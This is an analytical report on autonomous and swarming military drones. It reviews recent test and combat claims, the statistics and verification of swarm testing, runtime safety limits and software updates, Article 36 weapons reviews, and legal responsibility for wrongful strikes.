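Auterion (2026), a drone software company, announced in January that one operator had used three drones to destroy three separate targets at Camp Blanding, a military range in Florida. The operator assigned the objectives and authorised the use of force. Software handled navigation, kept the drones in formation and out of each other's way, and guided them over the last stretch to their targets. This fits single operator, multi-platform control. The software clearly coordinated the flights, but nothing in the announcement indicates that the drones chose the targets or reassigned them among themselves.

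According to Auterion, the test took place in a "contested, operationally realistic environment" and showed that one operator can attack many targets. The company doesn't mention jamming or say whether the targets moved or how many attempts came before the successful one. Three hits out of three are also weak evidence of reliability. If each drone had a 70% chance of hitting its target, independently of the others, all three would still hit about one time in three.

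Accounts differ on who carried out the strike. Auterion wrote in its release that American service members "observed" the operation, while the trade magazine Defense and Munitions printed nearly the same text with "conducted" instead. The difference matters to a buyer because a product that works for the engineers who built it may not work for a tired soldier with two weeks' training.

*Auterion conducts live fire swarm drone strike test* (Biggs, 2026) describes the event as the first live-fire test of the company's swarm product. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, told Biggs that the company had also shown groups of 22 drones with the US Marine Corps. He wants to build a system that would let a commander direct many groups from launchers placed in advance, but said the "coordination piece right now does not exist".

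Meier wants it because he thinks the United States, Britain and Germany can't quickly match Ukraine's large pool of trained pilots. That is a sound argument for using fewer pilots per drone, but doing so doesn't reduce the number of people needed to check targets, which was the bottleneck in the earlier example of 80 nominations an hour.

### A drone that chose its own target in Sweden

In a test in Karlskoga, Sweden, in January 2026, there was only one drone, but it had a larger part in the attack. According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA, which relayed a TechRadar report, the drone flew over a snowy test range, found several objects and rated an armoured engineering vehicle the most valuable. It then flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive on it. The software came from the Swedish company Scaleout Systems and the aircraft from BAE Systems.

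People had defined the mission, set its limits and started it. A pilot with a working link to the drone stood by throughout but didn't intervene. The drone relied on a "human-drawn map", according to the headline of Amir (2026), *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. Under the American definition, the drone was an autonomous weapon system because nobody selected the vehicle after launch. It was also a supervised one, because the pilot could have taken over.

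Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) explains how the software gets from a sighting to an attack. The software combines repeated sightings of an object to estimate its position, then ranks the objects by a weighted score. If the chosen object disappears from view, the drone flies to where it last saw the object and looks again. According to the company, position estimates came within 1 to 2 metres of the target, and pursuit stayed stable when the camera briefly lost sight of it.

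The two accounts differ in some respects. Scaleout names a different aircraft and different targets (a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle), and describes a mission with no network connection, whereas InternetUA says the link stayed up. They may describe two flights at the same event. Scaleout also gives the location as "deep in the Swedish arctic", but Karlskoga is about 800 kilometres south of the Arctic Circle. The temperature was −18°C, and there was fog, which the company says challenged its recognition models. It gives no figures for missed objects or false alarms.

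Every target on Scaleout's list is a military vehicle. The test asks a drone to choose the most important of three legitimate targets, which it could do without being able to tell a command vehicle from a delivery van. A harder test would include civilian vehicles, an ambulance and an area with no lawful target, where the drone should do nothing.

InternetUA notes that BAE's press release about the three-day event didn't mention the strike. The omission casts little doubt on the strike, since about 20 companies took part, but it leaves Scaleout as the main first-hand source. Scaleout calls coordination among several drones the "logical next step", so the test provides no evidence about swarms.

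### The US Army's demonstration in Germany

On 12 November 2026 the US Army held a live-fire demonstration at Grafenwoehr in Germany. According to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Army launches drones from an unmanned ground vehicle in live-fire test* (2026), one drone dropped smoke on a target. Other drones then launched from an uncrewed ground vehicle and struck the target "autonomously". In a separate strike, soldiers from the 173rd Airborne Brigade flew a drone by hand using video from its camera.

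*US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (Singsit, 2026) describes the same event in terms of swarms and coordinated strikes. Defence Industry Europe doesn't give the number of drones launched from the vehicle or describe any exchange of information among them. Several drones sent to the same place one after another would fit its account equally well.

It is also unclear what "autonomously" means here. If a person chose the target and smoke marked it, the drones only had to find a conspicuous spot and fly into it. If the drones had to search an area and decide what to attack, the demonstration was closer to the Swedish one. In any case, the US Army's stated aim was more modest: to find out whether cheap commercial technology combined with existing weapons can extend a unit's reach and keep soldiers out of danger.

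Launching drones from a ground vehicle is useful even if the drones don't swarm. RUSI mentions an American demonstration in which a ground vehicle launched 20 drones for a mine-clearing project, and reports that small drones launched from Ukrainian uncrewed boats have destroyed expensive air defences. In both cases, the vehicle or boat helps mainly by carrying the drones closer to where they are needed.

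### Uncrewed jets, and exercises without real enemies

The US Air Force is developing much larger drones, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly alongside crewed fighters. In early October 2026 the pilot of an F-22 controlled one in flight for the first time, according to *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026). On 26 October several of the drones flew together using Shield AI's Hivemind software, according to *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation* (Comoglio, 2026). *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that they also carried out tactics for fighting aircraft too far away to see.

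The claim about the formation comes from Shield AI and is plausible. Flying fast jets close together under software control is an achievement, but it doesn't show how the aircraft coordinated. A group of jets could stay together by following leaders, as the 50 drones in California did in 2015. Controlling one aircraft from an F-22 also doesn't show that a pilot could manage four in a fight, when the pilot would have less attention to spare.

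The US Navy has tested something similar with a mixture of real and virtual aircraft. NAVAIR (2026), the Navy's aviation command, describes an exercise in which a virtual F/A-18 led real BQM-177A jets, which the Navy normally uses as practice targets. The jets had to defend assigned patrol areas and responded when simulated enemy aircraft approached. This setup is a safe and cheap way to repeat the same encounter many times with small changes, but a simulated enemy uses only the tactics its programmers thought of.

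Ground forces are running similar experiments. In 2026, soldiers from Australia, Britain and the United States programmed groups of drones on Salisbury Plain in England. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) describes the drones as "autonomously picking out targets among woodlands". That covers the "find" step and perhaps part of "fix". Finding objects under trees is difficult enough to be worth testing separately. The British account emphasises getting machines from different countries to exchange data, a problem the American services also have among themselves.

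Autonomous groups of drones may become common first in defence against other drones, because a human reviewer may be too slow, as with incoming missiles, and an attack drone has nobody on board. Lockheed Martin (2026) reported that at a US Army event its defensive drones formed a "wall" in the air that blocked an opposing swarm in real time, though this is the manufacturer's own claim. Such a system could still hit a friendly or civilian drone, and falling wreckage could endanger people on the ground. The French company Thales has begun flight trials of a system that lets drones work together under one operator, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*.

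### First-hand evidence from China

China's best-documented work comes from its universities. In 2022 a Zhejiang University team reported in *Science Robotics* that ten palm-sized drones had flown through a bamboo forest without a central computer steering them. Each drone used its own camera and computer to avoid the stems and plan its path, which it broadcast so that the others could keep clear. This was a small swarm by the strict definition, and other researchers can examine the method. The experiment demonstrated navigation and coordination, but the drones did not choose targets.

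The military evidence is more limited. The state-owned China Electronics Technology Group announced in 2017 that it had flown 119 small fixed-wing drones as a group, and in 2020 it released a video of attack drones launching from tubes on a truck. Both accounts come first-hand from the developer, but a video of a launch can't show whether the drones later shared information or followed preloaded routes.

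RUSI warns that popular visions of Chinese swarms over Taiwan sometimes draw on pre-programmed light shows. The research in Hangzhou shows that the basic coordination methods are well within China's reach, so it may be able to field swarms even though little has been published. Its armed forces have not fought a major war since 1979, so there is no combat record like Ukraine's to compare with its announcements.

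### Are swarms in use?

RUSI says that swarms have not been used in Ukraine on any meaningful scale, although *Drone Swarms Go to War* opens by calling autonomous, coordinated swarms "a battlefield staple" there. Resilience Media, covering a test of drones from several manufacturers, says that first-person-view drones in Ukraine are still mostly flown one by one. Bates and Quick had not found a true swarm anywhere.

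Much of the disagreement disappears once the cases are sorted by what the drones did.

| Case | Did one person or crew direct several drones? | Did the drones divide the work? | Did they choose targets without human approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider's Web | No, reportedly one pilot each | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| Swarmer in Ukraine | Yes, usually three drones | Yes, the order and timing of attacks | No |
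| Russia's V2U | Unclear | Claimed | Claimed |
| Chasiv Yar | Unclear | Unclear | Claimed |
| Florida | Yes, three drones | Only spacing and formation, as far as is known | No |
| Sweden | No, only one drone | No | Yes, with a pilot standing by |

Swarmer's groups and the Florida test both count as swarms if the term covers any group of drones under one crew. RUSI defines battlefield swarming as groups of "collectively intelligent drones that autonomously react to new situations". Swarmer's groups partly meet that definition, since they adapt to each other and to their remaining batteries and bombs, but they can't take evasive action when someone shoots at them, a common situation in war. Bates and Quick also consider whether a group keeps working after losing any one of its members. The typical group of three might not, because a single reconnaissance drone supplies the video for choosing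 targets.

The rest of the disagreement is about scale. Around 2024, Ukrainian crews were planning about 106,000 drone missions a month with Delta's booking tool, or more than 900,000 in nine months. One unit's 100 missions with Swarmer would be about one in 9,500 of that total. Even if 100 units had used the software equally often, it would have accounted for only about 1% of missions. The periods don't match exactly, and use may have grown since, but the figures explain how an officer can truthfully describe these groups as routine in his unit while RUSI sees no meaningful use across the front, though "battlefield staple" is too strong for either definition.

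CSIS says that nobody has fielded full onboard autonomy, but also that Russia fields fully autonomous systems. Both statements could be true if the first refers to drones that can handle an entire mission in changing conditions and the second to drones that pick their own target after launch. The American definition of an autonomous weapon system requires only the second ability. If Ukraine's description of the V2U is right, the drone meets that definition even if it navigates poorly and often attacks the wrong target.

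Coordination and autonomous target selection also seldom appear together in the evidence. A person picks the targets for Swarmer's coordinated drones, and the Swedish drone that picked its own target flew alone. Only the V2U case and the Chasiv Yar report involve both a group of drones and targets that no person approved, and they have the least public proof of the combat cases. Secrecy may partly explain this, since an army that used such drones would have reasons not to disclose it.

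### Routine, demonstrated, claimed and not shown

| Status | What drones have done | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Attack under individual pilots | Years of combat in Ukraine |
| Routine | Continue for a time without a live link to a person | Fairly common in Ukraine, though this alone doesn't show who chose the target |
| Routine in at least one unit | Divide an attack on a target that a person chose, in groups of about three | A Ukrainian officer's account of more than 100 uses |
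| Demonstrated | Strike three targets under one operator | The manufacturer's account of one test |
| Demonstrated | Find, rank and strike a target within limits set by people, as a single drone | The developer's account and press reports |
| Demonstrated | Fly in a group through a forest without central control | A published civilian experiment with ten drones |
| Claimed | Fly combat jets in formation and carry out air-combat tactics | The software company, through the trade press |
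| Claimed | Block an opposing swarm without human steering | The manufacturer |
| Claimed | Select targets in combat without human approval, as the V2U | Ukrainian intelligence, largely from wreckage |
| Claimed | Kill soldiers without human approval, in a group of ten | One drone developer, unconfirmed by Kyiv |
| Not shown | Find, choose and attack targets jointly in large groups under heavy jamming | No public test or combat record with enough detail |
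| Not shown | Reliably spare civilians, the wounded and people surrendering when no person approves the attack | No published error rates from realistic conditions |

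## Testing a group of drones before use

Testers would have to fly a whole group of drones to measure its error rates. A manufacturer can fly one drone hundreds of times and learn how well it navigates, recognises trucks and copes with a lost link. Those flights can't show how 20 of the same drones will behave together, because each will also react to the other 19.

### Unexpected group behaviour

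Suppose 20 drones are sent to search a hillside, and each is always either searching, inspecting a sighting or flying home to recharge. The group then has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible combinations of states. Checking one combination per second would take about 110 years, even without counting differences in terrain, weather, battery charge or lost messages. An adversary makes testing harder by looking for the combinations that cause trouble.

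Most combinations are probably harmless, but testers don't know in advance which ones aren't. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) describes a swarm held in place by one robot whose wheels didn't turn. Everything else on the robot worked, so its neighbours presumably kept treating it as a member and stayed close. Testing that robot alone would have shown that it couldn't move, but not that it would hold back the swarm.

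The problem is worse because engineers program the individual robots in a swarm but want a particular result from the group, which they often achieve by trial and error, according to *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* (2018).

### What 300 trials without a failure show

If a group of drones fails in a fraction p of trials, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1%, 300 trials would all succeed about 4.9% of the time. So 300 trials without a failure show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, the upper limit after n trials without a failure is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that a group fails less than once in 1,000 missions would therefore take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

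A single failure raises the number of trials needed for the 1% claim from 300 to about 470. If engineers then change the software to fix the fault, the earlier successes belong to a different version and, strictly speaking, the count starts again.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and the conditions match those of later use. Twenty drones flying together in the same wind with the same software count as one trial of the group, not 20. If a team spreads 300 trials evenly over ten kinds of weather and terrain, it has 30 for each kind, which can only rule out failure rates above about 10% in that kind.

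Published tests are often small. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) compares language models that manage ten simulated drones. Each configuration had ten runs, all in clear, stable weather and from the same starting conditions. Even if all ten runs succeeded, the true failure rate under those conditions could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

### Simulation and live trials

Simulation is the cheapest way to test a group in many situations. *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages of testing, starting with simulation. The drone's software first flies a simulated aircraft, and then the real flight hardware runs in a simulated world. Real drones then fly in a controlled area and finally in the places where people will use them.

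Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, compared simulations with trials of real robots. Five robots wandered at random around a mock cloakroom, looking for small platforms to carry to a drop-off area. They were not supposed to enter a zone in front of the fire exit. The researchers ran 1,000 simple simulations, ten detailed ones and five trials with real robots, each lasting 200 seconds.

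The robots broke the rule at every level. In the detailed simulation, a robot was in the forbidden zone for 46 seconds on average, compared with 73 seconds in the real trials. More than one robot was in the buffer zone around it for 11 seconds in simulation and 44 in reality. Because the simulation understated the problem, a developer who tolerated up to 60 seconds in the forbidden zone would have approved robots that exceeded that limit in reality. Chance may explain part of the gap, because the robots moved at random and there were only five real trials.

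Live trials can expose problems that a simulator leaves out, but they are rare. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) surveyed 330 research papers on swarms and similar systems. Only 8% included an outdoor experiment, and 1% included an outdoor flight of more than three drones.

One research team's simulator assumed perfect radio links. When the team flew eight drones outdoors, only about 60% of the expected messages arrived. Two of the drones had much more variable message delays than the others, although all eight had identical hardware and software. A calculation with a time limit of 5 milliseconds sometimes took 15 or 16.

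A live trial shows directly how drones perform in the conditions on the day, but testers can't safely stage every dangerous situation. They also choose which data to report. *Flocking behavior for dynamic and complex swarm structures* reports results for steady flight only and excludes the data from take-off, landing and moving into position. That is reasonable for judging how well drones keep formation, but a buyer would also need to know how often they collide during take-off.

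### Proving properties of a model

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a system meets a requirement. In one common method, model checking, software explores every state that a model of the system can reach. If the requirement can fail, the checker produces a sequence of steps leading to the failure. Abeywickrama and colleagues used this method on the cloakroom. For the model built from the simple simulation, the checker produced a sequence of steps that put a robot in the forbidden zone at step 11.

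The number of states limits this method too. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) cites experiments in which checking detailed models was feasible only for swarms of fewer than four robots. Engineers can reduce the number of states by counting how many drones are in each mode instead of tracking each drone. For 20 drones and three modes, that cuts the number from 3.5 billion to 231. But a model that records only "two drones inspecting, 18 searching" can't show whether the two are inspecting the same rock.

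A proof also covers only the model. Abeywickrama and colleagues built their model from averaged simulation data, so any errors in the simulation, such as understating the time spent near the fire exit, would carry over into it. Proofs about single robots are also not enough to prove how the group will behave, and *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* treats the link between the two as an open problem.

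*AERoS* (2023) proposes a process for assuring the safety of swarms in which the verification method depends on the requirement. It recommends physical or simulated tests for the effects of a faulty motor, because the physics is hard to model, and formal verification for questions such as how long robots stay in a given mode.

### Limits that apply during flight

Testers can't check every situation in advance, so designers also add runtime limits, which are rules that software enforces while the drones fly. A geographic boundary, for example, can turn a drone back even if its planning software directs it onward.

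Suppose a survey drone has to stay away from a hospital helipad. At 15 metres a second, it travels 45 metres in the three seconds it needs to detect the boundary and turn. Its position estimate may also be off by up to 50 metres, so its designers have to set the boundary at least 95 metres outside the protected zone. If the drone loses satellite navigation and its position error grows to 175 metres, it may fly over the helipad while its software shows it outside the boundary. A boundary also provides no way to distinguish between the people inside the area where the drone may operate.

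Phillips and colleagues tested a limit on each drone's movement that depends on the other drones in the group. Every half second, each drone calculated a box containing all the positions it could reach in the next four seconds and broadcast it to the others. If a drone received a box that overlapped its own, it braked and hovered until the ground station cleared it to continue. When the researchers deliberately ordered the drones to the same point, the software detected all 140 forced collisions, on average 3.2 seconds before impact.

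If the 140 attempts were independent, they would support a failure rate below about 2%. But drones that fly together share weather, software and radio conditions. If only the six flights with all eight drones are counted as independent, the failure rate could be as high as 39%. The result is still impressive given how many messages were lost. If each message has a 60% chance of getting through, at least one of five will arrive about 99% of the time, provided the losses are independent.

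Limits can also interfere with the task. In the simple cloakroom simulation, robots were more often avoiding one another than searching or carrying, and Abeywickrama and colleagues warn that the robots could move constantly without finishing anything. Rules about the whole group are even harder to enforce when communication links fail. If a rule allows at most two drones to approach one place and the network splits, each half could send two.

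### When an update undoes earlier tests

These results apply only to the version of the system that was tested. Phillips and colleagues changed their software between two rounds of flights and cut the slow calculation to 5.3 milliseconds. In the second round, however, the slowest message took 2.8 seconds to arrive, up from just under one second in the first. They give no cause, and the radio conditions may have differed. A message that late left only 1.2 seconds of a four-second forecast, and a team that retested only the calculation would have missed the longer delay.

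A new recognition model can invalidate earlier test results even if it is better on average. If it scores everything slightly higher, more false detections, such as warm rocks, will pass the old threshold. An infrared camera makes errors of its own, and measurements of how often two ordinary cameras make the same mistake don't show how often an ordinary camera and an infrared camera will do so.

A new data feed can cause problems even if the drones and their software stay the same. If the feed carries sightings that already reach the map by another route, software may count them twice.

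When many units share a platform, one faulty update can affect all of them at once. Maven, one such platform, has more than 100,000 users. Updates rarely reach every device at the same time, so a group may fly with a mix of software versions. If each of ten components can be old or new, there are 1,024 possible combinations. Crews also alter the hardware. *Speed and Risk* (2026) describes a technician in a Ukrainian workshop who had found room for electronics in an empty part of a drone's cable spool.

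Repeating 300 live trials after every weekly update would require 15,600 trials a year. A more realistic plan is to rerun simulations and automated checks after each update and save live trials for changes that affect how drones find targets, share information or stop.

American policy is moving towards continuous testing. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since September, directs the armed services to test software throughout its life and to monitor how AI functions perform in operation. A person must review AI-written changes to safety-critical or security-critical code. Officials are also supposed to accept shared evidence, such as security scans, from other parts of the department instead of repeating the assessment. This saves time, but while a security scan is equally valid everywhere, a recognition test that one unit ran in a desert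 may not be valid for another unit operating in a forest.

### The weapons review under Article 36

Test results are also used in a legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, explains that the reviewer considers normal or expected use, not every possible misuse, and may approve a weapon with conditions.

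Article 36 binds the more than 170 states that are party to the protocol. Few seem to comply. Fewer than 20 states were known to conduct reviews, according to a 2019 article that Buchan cites. Israel and the United States are not parties but conduct reviews. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. Buchan argues that every state must at least review a weapon before fielding it, because all states have a duty to ensure respect for the law of war.

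Reviewers also have to decide which parts of a network the duty covers. In Buchan's view, attacking with swarms of AI-enabled drones is a method of warfare and needs a review. He thinks software like Lavender also needs one, because it directly affects an army's ability to attack and is therefore a means of warfare, even if people make the final decisions. He would not require a review of software that only maps terrain.

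The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so targeting software that advises people could go unreviewed there unless officials treat it as an integral part of a weapon. Buchan regards Israel's Iron Dome air defence as a single weapon system because it runs continuously from identifying a missile to engaging it. This reasoning is harder to apply to Maven because people take part in its targeting process.

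A state that buys a system can't rely on the seller's legal opinion or on another state's review. If Delta counts as a means of warfare, Germany would have to examine it for itself, including any uses that Ukraine never considered. Outsiders would probably learn little about the result, since states usually keep reviews secret.

### Reviewing a network that keeps changing

States disagree about when a change requires another review. Britain says it reviews any change in a system's use or capability, and Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service. Buchan thinks only a material change requires a new review, so making a drone smaller and lighter to save fuel would not require one. The table's other rows apply Buchan's test to a drone network.

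| Change | What it may affect | New legal review? |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, lighter drone | Fuel use | No |
| New recognition model | How often the software mistakes civilians for targets | Yes, if tests show materially different errors |
| Infrared camera | Use at night, with new kinds of error | Probably, because the expected use changes |
| New data feed | Age and independence of the evidence | Yes, if it can materially change which targets the software nominates |
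| Approval of areas instead of single targets | What a person decides | Yes |

The German research institute GIGA argues that machine-learning systems change unpredictably in use, which makes a review before deployment meaningless. This objection is serious for software that keeps learning in the field, but weaker for a model that developers freeze between releases, because a reviewer can approve one version and require retesting of the next. The shared picture is harder to review, since it changes every minute even if the software stays the same. A reviewer can't approve its contents in advance but can set conditions for using it, such as requiring a recent image before any attack on a fixed site.

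Buchan gives the example of an armed uncrewed vehicle that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well in other conditions. The reviewer could approve it and give commanders a checklist of the conditions it needs. For a drone network, the list might also include the software versions, the size of the group and the permitted data feeds.

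Conditions for use work best when testers can measure them. "Good weather", for example, is too vague if the software fails to recognize targets in moderate fog. If a reviewer allows the software to mistake no more than 0.5% of civilian trucks for launchers, testers need about 600 independent civilian examples without a mistake to support that limit. Testers can't use such a figure to determine whether an attack would be proportionate, because that depends on the particular attack.

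Oktenli argues in the Lieber Institute article that the review should also cover the composition rule, and that the reviewer should be able to state where human judgement lies in each mode of operation, including the mode a drone enters after losing contact. If a network requires human approval while its links work but lets drones continue alone when the links fail, both arrangements need review.

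### Fielding first and correcting later

Slow testing also has drawbacks. An article in The Cipher Brief reports the argument that governments must use technology that can take soldiers out of danger, and says Ukraine's leaders have reached the same conclusion under much greater pressure. Test results can also go out of date, because a drone that passed last year may fail against newer jamming. The Pentagon's AI strategy memo of January 2026 sets "acceleration expectations", according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

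The statistics partly support this argument. Suppose an update causes one additional wrongful strike per 1,000. Ruling out such a fault before use would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, which few programmes could run, so some faults will appear only in use. But at the average American rate in Iran of 340 targets a day, the update would cause about five wrongful strikes in two weeks. If only a tenth of the strikes in that period used the update, the expected number would be about 0.5.

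Militaries that field software early need to release it gradually, record which version each unit used and be able to restore the previous one. The Department of War's instruction calls for records of AI models and versions and for mechanisms to roll software back. Commanders also need a way to deal with drones that are out of contact when they order a version withdrawn, for example by letting that version's permission to attack expire.

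The hardest requirement to meet is detecting mistakes. A crash or a lost link shows up in the software's data, but a strike on a misidentified family may look like a success. Someone outside the network therefore has to investigate and have the authority to suspend the update. Early release is easier to justify for software that keeps drones from colliding, where a fault usually damages equipment or causes delays, than for a change that widens what drones may attack, where a fault may not be discovered until it has killed people.

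## Who is responsible when a strike goes wrong

When a fault kills people, someone has to establish who is responsible. Suppose a rocket launcher and a timber lorry drive into the same stretch of forest, and when they come out, tracking software swaps their identities and attaches the launcher's track to the lorry. The last clear picture of the launcher came from an allied army's drone, but the ally shared only the position, label and time, not the picture. An officer at headquarters looks at the track for 40 seconds and approves an attack. By then the sighting is 25 minutes old. The software normally displays a warning when a sighting is that old, but the officer's commander switched the warning off a week earlier because it slowed the work.

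Three drones from three units of the same army fly to a lorry carrying logs, and the recognition software on each drone mistakes the logs for rocket tubes. The explosions kill the driver and two passengers and destroy all three drones. Nobody involved meant to hurt a civilian. The manual warns that the software can confuse one tracked object with another under trees.

### What the state answers for

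*Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) treats state responsibility as the baseline. A claimant has to show that conduct broke one of the state's international obligations and that the conduct counts as the state's own. The second is easy to show here, because whatever soldiers do as soldiers counts as an act of their state. The claimant doesn't have to find out which of the three units made the mistake, or whether the officer or the commander was more at fault.

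Showing a breach is harder because the rule of distinction forbids making civilians "the object of attack", which some lawyers read as covering only deliberate attacks, and the officer was aiming at a launcher. Bo and colleagues report that governments disagree too. The United States holds that unintended harm from an accident or malfunction is not a violation "as such", while Switzerland holds that states remain legally responsible for unlawful harm caused by their autonomous weapons, even through a malfunction.

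The claimant has a better argument under the duty of precaution. Lawyers often judge whether attackers did everything feasible to verify a target by asking what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available. Three drones with cameras were already on their way to the lorry, so getting a fresh picture was feasible if any of them had a working link. Someone had also chosen to switch off the warning, although the swapped track itself looks like a malfunction.

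A state is responsible for a software company's mistakes if the company was acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state adopts the conduct as its own. Otherwise, the state is still responsible for its own failures, such as an inadequate weapons review before it fielded the software.

A state that has broken the law must stop, offer assurances against repetition if the circumstances require them, and make full reparation. If the dead were foreigners, their government could demand all three. If an army fighting on its own territory killed its own citizens, no foreign state has suffered an injury. Other states can still object to the breach of an obligation owed to the whole international community, but the families would probably depend on their own government for compensation. Some governments pay in such cases without admitting fault.

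### What the officer knew and intended

A war crime requires a guilty state of mind as well as a forbidden act. Of the two main treaties, Additional Protocol I refers to attacks made "wilfully", while the Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, refers to attacks directed "intentionally". Bo and colleagues compare how lawyers interpret the two words, and the table shows how their findings apply to the officer.

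| What the officer thought | War crime under Additional Protocol I? | War crime under the Rome Statute? |
|---|---|---|
| Knew it was a civilian lorry and wanted to hit it | Yes | Yes |
| Was practically certain it was civilian and approved anyway | Yes | Yes |
| Saw a real chance that it was civilian and accepted the risk | Yes, according to the Red Cross commentary and international tribunals, though some disagree | Disputed, and many scholars say no |
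| Never thought of the possibility, but should have | No | No |

On the facts given, the officer belongs in the last row. A prosecutor might argue that anyone who approves a target in 40 seconds accepts the risk of a mistake, but would have to prove that the officer knew of the risk. Having read the manual's warning about trees would be evidence of that knowledge. If the army never gave the officer the manual, it failed to train the officer properly, and the question is again the state's responsibility. Some countries punish certain negligent war crimes under their own law. Elsewhere, the officer might face military discipline.

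Suppose that two minutes before impact a drone operator reports seeing logs, and the officer does nothing. Failing to call off the attack would breach the duty of precaution, but lawyers disagree about whether it would be a war crime. Additional Protocol I requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act, while the countries negotiating the Rome Statute couldn't agree on a general rule about such failures and left it out.

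The treaties also differ on whether the attack must have hurt anyone. Additional Protocol I requires that it killed or injured someone, while under the Rome Statute directing it at civilians is enough. A prosecutor charging the crew of the third drone under the Protocol might therefore have to show that the people in the lorry were still alive when that drone hit.

### Why command responsibility may not reach the commander

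Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are criminally liable for war crimes they didn't order if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing them, or were about to, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Because "should have known" is a much lower bar than intent, the doctrine seems well suited to autonomous weapons, and some lawyers present it as the answer to gaps in accountability.

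Command responsibility probably doesn't apply in the lorry case, because it requires a crime by a subordinate. If the officer lacked the intent for a war crime, there was no crime for the commander to prevent. Some lawyers have tried to hold the commander responsible anyway by comparing the weapon to a subordinate. Others reply that a subordinate's offence must be one a court could charge, and a machine can have neither intent nor knowledge. The second view fits better with the principle governments accepted in 2019 that accountability can't pass to machines.

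The doctrine also requires effective control over the subordinate. The headquarters commander controlled the officer, while three other commanders controlled the crews that launched the drones. None of the three could have corrected the track, but each could have told a crew to look again before impact.

The headquarters commander is still answerable for switching off the warning, whatever the officer's state of mind, because that was the commander's own act. A military disciplinary hearing could deal with it even if no criminal court could. Bo and colleagues cite lawyers who would go further and call a commander negligent for not installing an available update that made a weapon more accurate.

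### The ally and the company

The launcher was at the reported position when the ally sent its report. A state is responsible for helping another to break international law only if it knew the circumstances, and some lawyers would also require that it meant to help. The ally meets neither condition. It held back the picture, which made the mistake harder to catch. This is a reason to change the agreement between the two armies, but a poor basis for accusing the ally.

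Developers could in principle be guilty of aiding a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, they must have acted "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, which would be very hard to show for engineers who wrote a warning into the manual. A war crime also needs a connection to an armed conflict, which is harder to prove if the developers did their work years before the war and easier if the company was sending out updates during the fighting. As with the commander, developers can be liable only if someone actually committed the crime. Claims for damages against the company would depend on national law.

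The likely result is that the state has to pay compensation, a commander may face discipline, and nobody has committed a war crime. Whether that is a defect in the law depends partly on whether anyone deserved a harsher punishment.

### Sparrow's argument and the replies

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known case that nobody can fairly be blamed for deaths caused by autonomous weapons. He starts from the premise that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for each death in it. In his view, soldiers owe their enemies this accountability as a minimum of respect, and relatives of the dead are entitled to know who decided on the killing and why.

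Sparrow then imagines an aircraft under the control of an advanced AI that bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. There was no error. The AI had reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame:

- The programmers are not to blame if they disclosed the risk, or if the machine learned from experience and made choices they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.
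- The commander accepted a risk by sending the weapon, as an artillery officer does. But the more a machine really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish the commander for its choices.
- The machine can't be punished, because punishment has to make the offender suffer in a way that people could take seriously.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but are not mature enough to be held responsible. He argues that using the weapons would therefore be unfair either to the people they kill, if no one is held responsible, or to the officer who is blamed for them.

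Sparrow's argument rules out a weapon only if it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible for what the weapon does. Sparrow accepted that accidents sometimes leave nobody to blame, and that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were comparable to other long-range weapons that can go astray. Sparrow also thought that requiring human approval would avoid the problem for a while, but that militaries would eventually remove the human to gain speed.

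One passage in Sparrow does come close to the lorry case. It describes a fighter pilot whose display shows icons that an AI has produced from radar and other data. The icons show, among other things, whether each object is friend or foe. If an icon is wrong, it is unclear whether anyone can still hold the pilot responsible. The officer at headquarters was in much the same position. So having a human make the final decision doesn't settle who is responsible for the information behind it.

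In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but they think a person of sufficiently high standing could volunteer to accept "blank check" responsibility for what autonomous machines do. This answers part of the complaint about fairness, since a general who agreed to the terms can't easily object later. The arrangement works better for resignations and public accountability than for prison, because consenting in advance doesn't establish the intent that a criminal conviction requires.

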